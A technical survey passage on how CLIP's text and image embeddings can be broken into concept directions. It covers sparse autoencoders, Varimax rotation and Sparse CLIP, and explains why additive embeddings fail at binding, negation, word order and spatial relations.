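Ozdemir and colleagues also deleted the ten largest contributions to the score, which changed the label for 16.9% of 5,000 images, compared with 1.4% when they deleted ten random concepts. They take this as evidence that CLIP uses these concepts causally, but the deletion changes the new classifier's sum, not CLIP's embeddings. Removing the ten largest terms from a sum also naturally lowers it more than removing ten at random. The label stayed the same for the other 83% of images, so most predictions don't depend on the ten concepts that an explanation would display.

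## Concept directions learned from the embeddings themselves

A fixed list of words contains only the concepts someone put on it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network, instead learns its dictionary from the embeddings. It reduces each embedding to a few active dictionary entries and rebuilds the embedding from them. Training adjusts the entries until the rebuilt embeddings are close to the originals. The entries have no names, so researchers have to infer what each one means from the texts or images that activate it.

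Learned dictionaries reconstruct embeddings well, but retraining can produce a different dictionary. In the main study of models like CLIP, only the most heavily used entries reliably reappeared after retraining. Entries that respond only to texts or only to images also accounted for most of the activation, which makes it hard to name a text direction by looking at images.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

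An SAE with $K$ entries first gives every entry a score for the embedding $x$. It then keeps the $k$ highest scores, sets the rest to zero and adds up the corresponding directions:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}(Wx+b),\qquad \hat x=\sum_{j=1}^{K} z_j d_j.$$

The first step is the encoder and the sum is the decoder. If three entries score 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 and $k$ is 2, the rebuilt embedding is $0.7d_1+0.5d_2$. Gradient descent adjusts the matrix $W$, the biases $b$ and the directions $d_j$ together to reduce the average squared error $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$. Computing the scores for an embedding takes one matrix multiplication, whereas SpLiCE solves a separate regression for each embedding.

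SAEs differ in which scores they keep. A JumpReLU SAE sets every score below a learned threshold to zero. A BatchTopK SAE pools the scores from a batch of embeddings and keeps the highest, so a caption that mentions many things can use more entries than a simple one.

Each entry has two vectors. Row $w_j$ of $W$ determines when the entry is active, and $d_j$ is the direction it adds to the sum. They can differ because the directions in a large dictionary overlap, so $w_j$ may have to point away from similar entries.

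Papadimitriou and colleagues trained SAEs on text and image embeddings together, using 600,000 embeddings of MSCOCO data from each of four models: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2, and AIMv2, a vision-language model trained with a different method. With the same number of active entries, the SAEs rebuilt the embeddings more accurately than an older factorisation method called Semi-NMF. BatchTopK did slightly better than the other SAEs, so the team used it for the rest of their analysis.

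### Why principal components are not enough

Principal component analysis (PCA) also learns directions from embeddings. It finds the $k$-dimensional subspace that minimizes the squared reconstruction error, which is useful for compression. But we can rotate the axes within that subspace in any way without changing the reconstructed embeddings.

Suppose half of our texts are about dogs and have the embedding (1, 0), and the other half are about boats and have the embedding (0, 1). Without centring, every direction accounts for the same share of the variation, so PCA can't single out a pair of axes. Sparsity favours the original axes, because each text needs only one nonzero coefficient along them. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, each text needs two, both of size 0.71.

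If we centre the embeddings first, PCA finds the single direction (0.71, −0.71), which contrasts dogs with boats and represents neither. With real data the variation usually differs between axes, so PCA does return definite axes, but these are the axes of greatest variation and needn't correspond to concepts.

### A test for preferred axes

Sparsity can only pick out meaningful axes if the embeddings have some. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* tests whether CLIP's image embeddings do. A random rotation would not change the statistics of embeddings with no preferred directions, so the test checks for patterns that a rotation would destroy.

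The test starts with a singular value decomposition (SVD), the calculation behind PCA, which gives each image a row of coordinates. The authors scale the coordinates so that each axis varies equally, because otherwise a direction would look special just for having a lot of variation. They also drop the first axis, which mostly reflects the mean.

They then compute two statistics. One is the average size of the kurtosis along each axis, which is large when most coordinates are near zero and a few are far from it. The other uses Varimax, a method from the 1950s for choosing axes in factor analysis. Writing $u_{i\ell}$ for the coordinate of image $i$ on axis $\ell$ after a rotation, Varimax looks for the rotation that maximises

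$$v=\sum_\ell\left[\frac1n\sum_i u_{i\ell}^4-\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_i u_{i\ell}^2\Bigr)^2\right].$$

This is the variance of the squared coordinates, summed over the axes. It is high when each image has a few large coordinates and many small ones. In the example with dogs and boats, it is 0.5 for the original axes and 0 after rotating them by 45 degrees.

To estimate the values expected by chance, the authors apply a different random rotation to each image's row. This preserves each row's length but destroys any direction the images share. For ImageNet photographs, both statistics were far outside the range of the rotated copies. The p-values were 0.62 and 0.81 for pictures of random noise and 0.55 and 0.60 for random vectors, so the test found no structure in either.

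This is good evidence that CLIP's image embeddings have preferred directions, but they could have them without being sums of concepts. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and if the photographs only clustered by class, that would break the symmetry too. The controls also don't show how much of the structure comes from training. Running the same photographs through an untrained encoder would help answer that, since Trager and colleagues and Uselis and colleagues both found some additivity in untrained encoders.

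### From a rotation to a dictionary

The paper then uses the Varimax rotation to build a dictionary. If the SVD of the scaled image embeddings, truncated to $k$ axes, is $UDV^\top$ and $R$ is the Varimax rotation, then the image loadings are $Z=UDR$ and the concept directions are the columns of $Y=VR$. Since $ZY^\top=UDV^\top$, the rotation doesn't change how accurately the embeddings are reconstructed. The concept directions are orthogonal, so there can't be more of them than embedding dimensions, whereas an SAE can have more.

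Varimax provably recovers the true concepts, apart from their order and sign, if the images are independent samples, the strengths of different concepts are independent of one another, and each strength has heavier tails than a normal distribution. For a concept that is either present or absent, the last condition holds when the concept occurs in fewer than about 21% of images or more than about 79%. Rare objects therefore satisfy it, but a background shared by half the photographs does not. Independence between concepts is harder to accept because some concepts tend to occur together, as surfboards and waves usually do.

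To name a direction, the method projects text embeddings onto it and picks the descriptions that score highest. One direction, which the authors chose by hand, got descriptions of butterflies feeding on flowers, while the corresponding axis from plain SVD mixed furniture with animals. A second direction, drawn at random, got pencils, drumsticks and screwdrivers, while plain SVD mixed screws with knitwear. The rotation seems to help, but two examples are too few to estimate how often.

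The directions also supported an analogy. Starting with the direction for a group of dogs, subtracting the one for a single dog and adding the one for a bird gave a direction whose highest-scoring images and texts were of groups of birds.

The Varimax method reconstructed image embeddings with higher cosine similarity to the originals than SpLiCE did at similar numbers of concepts, but the two methods count concepts differently. With 50 Varimax concepts, all images share the same 50 directions and can have a small loading on every one, whereas SpLiCE selects a separate small set of words for each image from a vocabulary of 15,000.

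The paper also proves that a fixed dictionary must leave some error if no combination of its entries can reproduce the true concepts. This probably doesn't explain SpLiCE's errors, because its 15,000 word vectors almost certainly span the 512-dimensional embedding space. If they do, some combination of them reproduces any vector, and the guaranteed error is zero. SpLiCE's errors come from using only a few words and only positive weights.

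### Removing background concepts

The most practical result is on Waterbirds, where classifiers tend to rely on the background. The authors decomposed CLIP ViT-B/32 image embeddings into 50 concepts. They scored descriptions such as "a landbird with a water background" against each concept and looked for concepts whose highest-scoring descriptions shared a background but named different birds. They set the loadings on those concepts to zero, rebuilt the embeddings and classified them with the captions "a landbird" and "a waterbird".

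They used similar methods to remove location from iWildCam, a set of wildlife camera photographs, and eyeglasses from a classifier of hair colour on CelebA. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

| Dataset | Measure | Original | Rebuilt from all 50 concepts | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | worst group | 38.1 | 39.0 | 60.7 |
| Waterbirds | average | 84.8 | 85.5 | 89.6 |
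| iWildCam | average | 6.2 | 3.8 | 18.8 |
| CelebA | worst group | 74.2 | 74.9 | 75.1 |
| CelebA | average | 81.2 | 78.1 | 82.6 |

The abstract of *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* reports a "22.6% increase in worst-group accuracy" on Waterbirds. This is a gain of 22.6 percentage points, from 38.1% to 60.7%, or 59% in relative terms. Rebuilding the embeddings without removing anything added only 0.9 points, so almost all of the gain comes from removing the background concepts.

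The gain is large, and average accuracy also rose, so the gains outweighed any losses in other groups. But the experiment doesn't show that the Varimax axes were responsible. Showing that would require comparing the result with that of removing the same number of plain SVD axes, chosen in the same way.

The evidence from the other datasets is weaker. On CelebA, accuracy on the worst group rose by less than one point. On iWildCam, accuracy tripled, but average recall per class was only 0.006. With 182 classes, a classifier that gave the same answer for every photograph would have an average recall of 1/182, or 0.0055, so the edited classifier may just have guessed common animals more often.

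### Directions that come back after retraining

A result from one trained dictionary could depend on its random starting point. To measure this, Papadimitriou and colleagues pair each entry of one dictionary with a different entry of another so that the average cosine between partners is as high as possible. They call this average the stability:

$$\text{stability}=\max_{\pi}\ \frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K} d_j\cdot d'_{\pi(j)},$$

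where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings.

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs with 4,096 entries each on the same SigLIP2 embeddings, changing only the random seed. The stability across runs was 0.16, which suggests that the dictionaries had little in common. But the 512 entries with the most energy, defined as average activation, accounted for about 99% of the total energy. When they compared only the top 512 entries from each run, the stability was 0.92.

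These two figures suggest that the remaining 3,584 entries hardly recur. If the top 512 also scored 0.92 in the full comparison, the rest would average about 0.05.

Many of the unstable entries still looked meaningful to people. The authors mention yaks and Valentine's Day hearts as rare concepts, and "red" and "two women" as common ones. The loss is an average over all the embeddings, so if one caption in 10,000 mentions a yak, an SAE with no entry for yaks has only a slightly higher loss. An unstable entry may therefore represent a real concept that is too rare for training to find reliably.

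The figure of 0.92 would be more informative if we knew the average cosine between entries that are not partners. Embeddings of the same kind share a large component, and if the high-energy directions share it too, even badly matched entries would be similar. The figure also comes from SigLIP2, not CLIP. For CLIP, the paper includes plots of dictionaries trained on different mixtures of text and image embeddings, from five images per text to five texts per image. The high-energy entries stay in similar places across the plots, but this is a visual comparison.

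### Whether matched directions do the same thing

Two entries with the same direction can still behave differently, because their SAE encoders may activate them on different inputs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) therefore compares the effects of removing them. The SAEs in this study work inside image encoders, on the vectors for individual image patches, so the results don't directly concern final embeddings or text.

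Li subtracted one entry's contribution from every patch at one layer, ran the remaining layers and recorded how the encoder's output changed. Li then did the same with the partner entry from an SAE trained with another seed. A removal counted as carrying over if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

| Encoder and layer | Entries in the SAE | Pairs that carried over |
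|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% |

Each row covers 2,560 pairs. Li used the third setting to design the test and the other three to evaluate it. No pairs carried over when the second SAE had random decoder directions or when Li shuffled the partners among trained entries. The successes therefore don't come from a lenient test, and at least some learned entries reflect something in the encoder.

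What an SAE entry does also depends on more than its direction. Li made copies of the SAEs that kept every decoder direction but swapped the encoder rows between entries. The partners then had a cosine of exactly 1, yet none of the 640 pairs carried over. The stability score compares only directions, so entries can do different things even when the score is high, as it is for SigLIP2.

The last two rows of the table are for the same layer of the same model, but halving the number of entries raised the share from 41% to 70%. Researchers choose the number of entries, so the share doesn't depend on the encoder alone. A smaller dictionary may have less room for rare concepts that training finds only by chance. This would fit the results on energy and Li's finding that entries that recurred in all the other seeds usually rebuilt more of the layer's variation than random sets of the same size.

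A single entry in one SAE could also correspond to several in another. Li tested this by fitting combinations of entries from the second SAE, but this added few matches. In the setting with 3,072 entries, the number that carried over rose only from 1,790 to 1,852.

### Learned directions and human concepts

Even a direction that always recurs might not represent anything people recognise. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) compares SAEs with concept bottleneck models, which learn one direction for each concept that people have labelled in the training images. Its experiments use image features from encoders other than CLIP.

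Both methods combine directions using nonnegative weights. The vectors a dictionary can build this way form its *concept cone*. An SAE can in principle express a labelled concept if the concept's direction lies inside the SAE's cone. The authors' coverage score is the share of the labelled directions' squared length that sparse, positive sums of SAE entries can reconstruct.

They also measure how well a linear function of the SAE's activations predicts the labelled concepts, whether the most active concepts for each image agree, and how closely individual entries align with labelled concepts. This table compares trained SAEs with untrained, random ones for a vision transformer. CUB is the collection of bird photographs.

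| Measure | ImageNet, trained | ImageNet, random | CUB, trained | CUB, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.013 | 0.914 | 0.195 | 0.750 |
| Prediction ($R^2$) | 0.763 | 0.204 | 0.807 | 0.707 |
| Agreement on top concepts (F1) | 0.172 | 0.047 | 0.129 | 0.073 |
| Alignment of entries | 0.343 | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.092 |

Random directions easily score highest on coverage. These SAEs had twice as many entries as dimensions, and positive sums of that many random directions have an even chance of reaching every point in the space. A cone can therefore contain every human concept even if the SAE has learned none of them. Rocchi and colleagues conclude that coverage is informative only alongside the other measures.

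On those measures, training clearly helped on ImageNet. On CUB, the trained SAE's individual entries were no better aligned with the labelled concepts than random ones, although its activations as a whole predicted those concepts somewhat better. Being able to predict a concept from the activations does not mean that the SAE has learned a direction for it.

The choice of SAE also mattered. Across six types trained on the same CUB features, coverage ranged from 0.19 to 0.60. Allowing more active entries improved coverage and prediction but made individual entries align less well with labelled concepts. Many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same vectors about equally well, so we can't use reconstruction error to determine which has the right concepts. Human labels can't settle this either because, as the authors stress, a labelled set is incomplete and reflects the choices of the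 people who made it.

Fixing the names beforehand avoids the problem of naming directions after they are learned. Li, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)*, give each label its own group of directions, which can be active during training only when the label applies to the image. Each group forms a cone, so the one for "animal" can represent differences between dogs and cats. Using one label's component of an image embedding improved searches for similar images, even for finer categories that were not among the training labels. Because the method is supervised, it can only separate concepts that someone has already labelled.

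### Directions for texts and directions for images

People usually name an SAE entry by looking at the inputs that activate it most. In a space that texts and images share, we might hope to understand a text direction by looking at pictures. To find out whether this works, Papadimitriou and colleagues gave each entry a modality score, the share of its activation that comes from images:

$$\text{modality}_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_i]}.$$

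A score of 1 means only images activate the entry, and 0 means only texts do. In all four models, the scores clustered near 0 and 1, and the entries there had almost all the energy. Most of the important text entries therefore have almost no activating images to inspect.

Many of these entries have directions nearly perpendicular to those that separate texts from images, which suggests that they do not merely record which kind of input they receive. The authors attribute the difference in activity between texts and images to the SAE's selection step, which keeps only the top $k$ scores. Suppose an entry for surfboards scores 0.30 on captions about surfing and 0.24 on photographs of it, and a score must reach 0.27 to be among the top $k$. The entry is then active for the captions but never for the photographs, although their scores are close.

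This explanation can't account for every entry, because many of the entries with the most energy do separate texts from images well. Training an SAE after subtracting the mean text embedding from the text embeddings and the mean image embedding from the image embeddings would show how much of the division comes from the modality gap. If the same entries then responded to both captions and photographs, the division would be weak evidence of how CLIP represents concepts.

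To link text entries with image entries, the authors propose a bridge score. For image entry $i$ and text entry $j$ it is

$$B_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[z_i^{\text{image}}\,z_j^{\text{text}}\bigr]\;(d_i\cdot d_j),$$

where the average is over matching images and captions. The first factor is high if the two entries tend to be active together, and the second if they point in similar directions. Multiplying them rules out some misleading pairs. An entry for waves may often be active alongside one for surfboards, for instance, but the pair gets a low score if the directions differ.

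In CLIP, a text entry about bananas linked most strongly to image entries for bananas on tables, bananas in people's hands and cut bananas. A single text direction can therefore correspond to several image directions, so even a well-chosen set of pictures might show only part of the text direction's meaning. The paper supports the score with examples like this but doesn't measure how often the links are right.

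The score also favours common concepts. The first factor is an average product that isn't corrected for chance, so an entry that is active for nearly every caption gets a high value with any common image entry. If two entries for yaks are active in only one image-caption pair out of 10,000, their average product is tiny even if they are always active together. Dividing by how often the entries would be active together by chance would make rare concepts easier to find.

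The captions that activate a text direction are therefore the best evidence for naming it, and linked images are a useful check. The same caution applies to naming image directions from text, as *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* does by projecting texts onto them. Projection avoids the SAE's selection step, but it still depends on a direction learned from images meaning the same thing for text.

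### Building sparsity into training

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) changed CLIP itself instead of analysing it after training. They widened the final projection from 768 to 55,296 coordinates, replaced every negative coordinate with zero, and otherwise trained the model much as usual, on 2.2 billion image–text pairs. In the sparser of their two models, about 260 coordinates (0.47%) were active per embedding.

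These two changes give the axes a meaning they lack in ordinary CLIP, where rotating all the embeddings together wouldn't change the loss. In Sparse CLIP, most rotations would make some coordinates negative, which the model doesn't allow. Non-negative coordinates also encourage sparsity, because two embeddings can have a dot product of zero only if they have no active coordinates in common. Training reduces the similarity of mismatched pairs, and it can do this by moving them onto different coordinates.

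Most of the resulting features responded to both texts and images, according to the same modality score. This was already true 1% of the way through training. Contrastive training therefore doesn't inevitably produce the division between text and image entries. We still can't tell whether the division comes from ordinary CLIP embeddings or from the SAEs, because Sparse CLIP differs from the earlier experiment in both the model and the way it produces features.

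Since the features respond to text, Qin and colleagues could name them by finding which of 98,619 words activated each one most. For most features, these words and the most strongly activating images had similar meanings, but a single word can still be a poor summary of a feature. One feature responded to pictures of British currency, buildings and food, but the words that activated it most were mainly city names. Another responded to both dog roses and rose hips.

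Sparsity did little harm to classification accuracy. On six standard image collections, the less sparse model had an average zero-shot accuracy of 75.6%, compared with 75.1% for an ordinary CLIP model trained for comparison. The sparse model was worse at matching images with full captions. On MSCOCO, it ranked the right image first for 43.7% of captions and the right caption first for 59.9% of images, compared with 45.5% and 62.7% for the ordinary model. The authors suspect that the sparse model concentrates on the main subject of an image, while these captions often describe several things.

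The features also changed a lot during training. One responded first to goatees, then to Ryan Gosling and finally to David Beckham. We can't rotate the axes, but what each one represents depends on how long training lasts. Retraining Sparse CLIP with a different seed would show whether the same concepts return. Qin and colleagues also say that findings from their sparse models don't directly transfer to existing dense ones, so we can't simply attach the names they found to directions in ordinary CLIP.

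## What a sum of concepts cannot represent

"A red car and a blue house" and "a blue car and a red house" name the same colours and objects. The captions differ only in binding, the information about which attribute belongs to which object. A perfect list of concepts would therefore be identical for both captions, and if CLIP's embeddings were exact sums of concepts, the two captions could get the same vector.

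### Two scenes with one vector

Suppose every phrase is exactly additive and the vector for a scene is the sum of the vectors for its phrases. Then

$$u_{\text{red car}}+u_{\text{blue house}}=2u_0+a_{\text{red}}+a_{\text{blue}}+b_{\text{car}}+b_{\text{house}}=u_{\text{blue car}}+u_{\text{red house}}.$$

No rescaling or readout can then tell the two scenes apart.

The four phrases in our example are not exactly additive, so the first scene sums to (4, 3) and the second to (4, 2). If we replace each phrase with its sum of ideal words, both scenes become (4, 2.5). The whole difference between the scenes therefore comes from the interaction residuals, which an additive model treats as error.

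Unequal weights can also separate the scenes. If the first phrase has weight $w_1$ and the second $w_2$, the two sums differ by $(w_1-w_2)(a_{\text{red}}-a_{\text{blue}})$. When Bhalla and colleagues joined two captions, the first counted for more than the second. But this difference only reveals which colour came first. The car is red if "red" and "car" both come first or both come second, and no linear probe on such a sum can detect that match. Knowing the first colour is enough to identify the car's colour only if captions always name the objects in the same order.

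### Captions as bags of words

*CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) describes a 2022 study in which Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared images with their captions and with rearranged versions of those captions. They concluded that CLIP often treats a caption as a bag of words, an unordered collection of concepts.

CLIP's training does little to make the encoders represent how a caption's concepts are arranged. A batch rarely contains both a caption and its rearrangement, as Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*. Matching the concepts is therefore usually enough for a low loss.

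A wrong match between an image and a caption doesn't tell us where the binding was lost. It could be missing from the text embedding or the image embedding, or it could be present in both in forms that don't correspond. Koishigarina and colleagues separated these possibilities with three sets of synthetic images, each showing two objects:

- *CLEVR* has cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours.
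- *PUG:SPAR* has pairs of animals, but the one on the left is always blue or grass-textured and the one on the right is always red or stone-textured.
- *PUG:SPARE*, which they made themselves, has 12 animals in eight colours and removes this link between colour and position.

They trained a separate linear probe for each object. The probe for cubes, for example, predicts the cube's colour from the embedding of a whole scene or caption. The test scenes used combinations of two coloured objects that were absent from training, although each coloured object, such as "red cube", could appear there. They also tested whether CLIP itself could choose between the right caption and one with the colours swapped. The table gives test accuracies for ViT-L/14.

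| Dataset | Probe on text | Probe on images | CLIP choosing a caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| PUG:SPAR | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| PUG:SPARE | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The probes recovered binding almost perfectly from text and from images, but CLIP scored only slightly above chance at matching the two.

Probes can succeed on vectors with very little structure, so Koishigarina and colleagues also trained control encoders to predict which colours were present in CLEVR without linking the colours to objects. Probes on these artificial bag-of-words embeddings scored 0.85 for text and 0.66 for images.

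These control encoders were not true bags of words. A probe given both colours, but not which object had which, would be right half the time when the colours differed and always when they matched. The colours match in one of eight combinations in CLEVR, so its accuracy would be about 0.56. The controls reached 0.85, so they must have retained some binding, perhaps because word positions survived in the text embeddings. Their score therefore overestimates what a bag of words can achieve. It does suggest that text embeddings acquire binding easily, even when training doesn't require it.

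As CLEVR scenes grew to as many as ten objects, probe accuracy stayed above 0.8 for text embeddings but fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6 for image embeddings.

In another test on image embeddings, a linear classifier had to detect a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. The classifier was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, while CLIP's zero-shot classification stayed at chance. A bag of concepts with exact counts could also pass this test, because spheres outnumber green objects only when the red sphere is present. But the counts would have to be precise enough to reflect a difference of one among dozens of objects.

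### Why small residuals can be enough

These probe results are compatible with the evidence that CLIP's embeddings are partly additive, because a probe can work with small residuals as long as they are consistent. In the four-phrase example, the two scenes differ in their second coordinate. If we shrink every residual to a hundredth of its size, the scenes move to (4, 2.505) and (4, 2.495), and a probe with the same direction and threshold still separates them, even though $R^2$ is almost exactly 1.

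CLEVR has 24 pairs of colour and shape. If each pair's vector were exactly the sum of a constant, a colour vector and a shape vector, the 24 vectors would span at most ten dimensions, one for the constant, seven for colour and two for shape. Without that constraint they can span 14 more, which hold the interactions between colour and shape. A 768-dimensional space has room for all 24. If the 24 vectors are linearly independent, a scene can be the sum of its objects' vectors and every pair can still be read out linearly. Adding objects together is therefore compatible with binding, provided the vector for each phrase is not itself exactly additive.

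Matching a caption to an image is more demanding. Write $t+\delta_t$ and $t-\delta_t$ for the embeddings of the two captions, and $v+\delta_v$ and $v-\delta_v$ for those of the two images they describe. CLIP chooses correctly for both images only if

$$\delta_v\cdot\delta_t>\lvert v\cdot\delta_t\rvert.$$

If the binding differences $\delta_v$ and $\delta_t$ are perpendicular, the left side is zero. CLIP then scores the same caption higher for both images, so it gets one right and one wrong. Accuracy would be 50% even if each embedding contained the binding perfectly.

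Koishigarina and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. The cosine similarity between the weights of the text probes and those of the image probes was only 0.20, 0.18 and 0.09 on the three datasets.

### Turning the text embeddings

If the text and image encoders store binding in different directions, a linear map might align them. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore developed LABCLIP, which replaces the score $v\cdot u$ with $v\cdot Au$ and trains the matrix $A$ with both encoders fixed. The training included captions with swapped colours as wrong answers.

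Accuracy at choosing the right caption rose to 0.95 on CLEVR, 0.97 on PUG:SPAR and 0.94 on PUG:SPARE. The cosines between text and image probes rose to between 0.65 and 0.78. Swapped captions were not essential, since training without them gave accuracies of 0.95, 0.97 and 0.90.

The map didn't generalise to new pairs of colour and shape. On an older version of the CLEVR task that keeps some pairs, such as "brown cube", out of training, LABCLIP scored 1.29% and a fine-tuned CLIP had scored 0.25%. Both scores are far below chance, so the trained models apparently favoured pairs they had already seen. When the team reshuffled the data so that every pair occurred in training, LABCLIP scored 94.3%. We would expect this pattern if each pair has its own interaction residual, because learning the one for "red cube" would help little with learning the one for "brown cube".

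The map also has a cost. After training on MSCOCO, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 0.56 to 0.46 for ViT-B/32.

### Negation

An additive embedding would represent "no" with a fixed vector $n$, so an image $v$ would score

$$v\cdot u_{\text{no umbrella}}=v\cdot u_{\text{umbrella}}+v\cdot n.$$

The term $v\cdot n$ is the same for "no umbrella" and "no dog", so it can't lower the scores of umbrella images in one search and dog images in the other. In the "no umbrella" search, the first term still raises the scores of umbrella images. To work, negation would have to reverse the concept's contribution, which adding a fixed vector can't do.

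CLIP comes close to this additive failure. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) used ViT-B/32 to embed the names of objects with and without "not". The two text embeddings differed by a vector of length 0.31, or a cosine of about 0.95. These difference vectors were also similar across objects, with an average cosine of 0.62. *Not Just What's There* (2026) plots CLIP text features, and "there is a woman" and "there is not a woman" lie near each other, away from other pairs of sentences.

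As a result, "a" and "no" led to almost the same search results. When Alshehri and colleagues ranked MSCOCO photographs for each query, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.94. For a query such as "no umbrella", a photograph without an umbrella outscored one with an umbrella only 11.2% of the time.

The text embeddings do contain some usable information about negation. Alshehri and colleagues removed the part of each negated embedding parallel to the embedding of the plain phrase, then ranked photographs by what remained. This ranked the right photograph higher about two-thirds of the time. When they swapped the remainders between objects, accuracy fell to 51%, so the useful part of "no umbrella" is specific to umbrellas. Like binding, it is an interaction between concepts, here between the negation and the object.

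For "neither A nor B", the remainder favoured the right photographs only 17% of the time, so amplifying it would make the results worse. The full score for such captions followed the average of the scores for A and B, even though the caption excludes both.

Sammani and colleagues found a clearer signal of negation inside the text encoder. They took 4,000 MSCOCO captions, had a language model write a negated version of each, and trained a linear classifier on the hidden state at the end-of-text marker. At the fourth layer, it recognised negated captions with at least 99% accuracy in three versions of CLIP. Accuracy was higher in the middle layers than in late ones. However, a classifier could succeed by detecting words such as "no" and "without", which is easier than identifying what a caption negates.

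Fine-tuning is the most common way to improve CLIP's handling of negation. *Know "No" Better* (2025) introduces NegationCLIP, whose text encoder was fine-tuned on generated captions containing negation. Of the five fine-tuned models that Alshehri and colleagues tested, NegationCLIP did best on queries such as "no umbrella", but it still matched them to the right photograph only 19.0% of the time. According to *SpaceVLM* (2025), the gains from fine-tuning the text encoder on particular datasets may not generalize to other negation tasks.

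Alshehri and colleagues instead leave the embeddings unchanged and handle the logic outside them. A language model splits the query into concepts and marks the negated ones. CLIP scores the image against each concept separately, and a formula turns each score into a number $p$ between 0 and 1. The method uses $1-p$ for negated concepts, then corrects CLIP's original score.

Suppose the query is "umbrella and no person" and an image has $p=0.9$ for both "umbrella" and "person". The adjusted values are 0.9 for "umbrella" and 0.1 for "no person". Their harmonic mean, which is low if either value is low, is 0.18, and the correction lowers CLIP's score by 0.12. If the image instead has $p=0.1$ for "person", both adjusted values are 0.9 and the score rises by 0.07. Both changes are large for CLIP scores.

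The repair raised accuracy from CLIP's 58.3% to 85.5% on the paper's own benchmark of paired captions, while the best fine-tuned model reached 73.2%. Performance on ordinary retrieval hardly changed. The repair depends on how well CLIP detects the single concepts, and accuracy was only 76.0% where detection was weakest. The improvement shows that CLIP's scores for non-negated concepts are useful, but it does not show that CLIP's text embeddings represent negation.

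Sammani and colleagues tried to strengthen the signal in the encoder by pushing the end-of-text state towards the classifier's direction at every layer. This raised the share of 900 simple queries with a correct top image from 44.9% to 54.3%, compared with 53.1% for a model fine-tuned on 12 million examples. A fixed push at the last layer can only favour the same kinds of image for every query, so any effect specific to the negated object must come from the pushes at earlier layers.

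The evaluation used a multimodal language model to judge the retrieved images because the usual benchmarks accept only one image per caption. For example, many photographs show a kitchen with no person in it, but those benchmarks count all but one as errors.

### Word order and relations

"The dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog" contain the same words, so the sum of their word vectors is the same. CLIP's text embeddings do depend on word order, but this helps match a caption to the right image only if the change in the embedding increases its similarity to that image relative to the wrong one.

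Koishigarina and colleagues tested this with ARO, a benchmark that includes captions with their words rearranged. CLIP ViT-B/32 picked the original caption for 60% of images from Flickr30k and 48% from MSCOCO. LABCLIP scored 84% and 81% when its training included shuffled captions. Without them, it scored 42% and 32%, lower than CLIP.

Some of the gain may come from detecting garbled text, regardless of the image. One shuffled caption reads "a dirt with a small road on a red moped on a helmet man". All image embeddings share a large component $m$, so the score $v\cdot Au$ contains a term $m\cdot Au$ that depends almost entirely on the text. Training can use this term to lower the scores of garbled captions for every image. SugarCrepe is a fairer test because its wrong captions are fluent. On its swapped captions, accuracy rose from 62% to 74%, a smaller but more convincing gain.

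Relations raise a similar problem. "A mug to the left of a plate" and "a plate to the left of a mug" share parts for "mug", "plate" and "left", so to tell them apart, a sum would need to record which object has which role. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that ViT-B/32 scores 31.9% on What'sUp, a benchmark of spatial relations where guessing scores 25%.

Learning to bind colours didn't help with spatial relations. LABCLIP trained on MSCOCO captions scored 31% on What'sUp, the same as CLIP. After training on half of the spatial data, it scored 54% on the other half, so the embeddings contain some information about spatial relations. But a readout learned from one kind of image may not work on another. When Kang and colleagues trained a small network to score pairs of CLIP embeddings on synthetic scenes, it reached only 25.4% on What'sUp.

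### Words that change each other's meaning

An additive model also uses the same vector for "green" whatever the word describes. As the "green house" images showed, dropping the interaction residual can remove an unwanted idiomatic meaning. But it also removes the information that distinguishes "a green house and a red car" from the same scene with the colours swapped. An editor who wants literal colours on the right objects therefore can't discard all the residuals.

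The meaning of a negation also depends on context. For example, "no smoking sign" usually refers to a sign that is present. The method of Alshehri and colleagues treats the phrase as a single concept, but this grouping comes from the language model that parses the query, not from CLIP.

### Does the geometry make failure inevitable?

Kang and colleagues argue that no amount of training could solve these problems. They claim to prove that if an embedding space with unit vectors and cosine similarity represents basic image content correctly, it can't also represent binding, spatial relations or negation.

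Their proof about binding concerns image embeddings and resembles the derivation for the red car and blue house. They first work out where the embedding of a two-object image should go. By their criterion, the best position is close to the embeddings of both single-object images and far from all others, which makes it the rescaled sum of those two embeddings. They then assume that giving an object an attribute adds the same vector whatever the object is, so swapping the attributes of two objects leaves the sum unchanged.

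The conclusion follows from those assumptions, but the paper only requires inequalities, which are weaker. For example, an image of a dog must score higher with "dog" than with "cat". If a finite set of vectors satisfies such inequalities strictly, we can move every vector slightly without breaking any of them. We can therefore add a small interaction for each attribute-object pair so that the swapped scenes no longer coincide. The paper adds random noise and finds that the swapped scenes still have a cosine of about 1, but it only requires a cosine below 1. The successful probes on image embeddings show that even a small difference can be useful.

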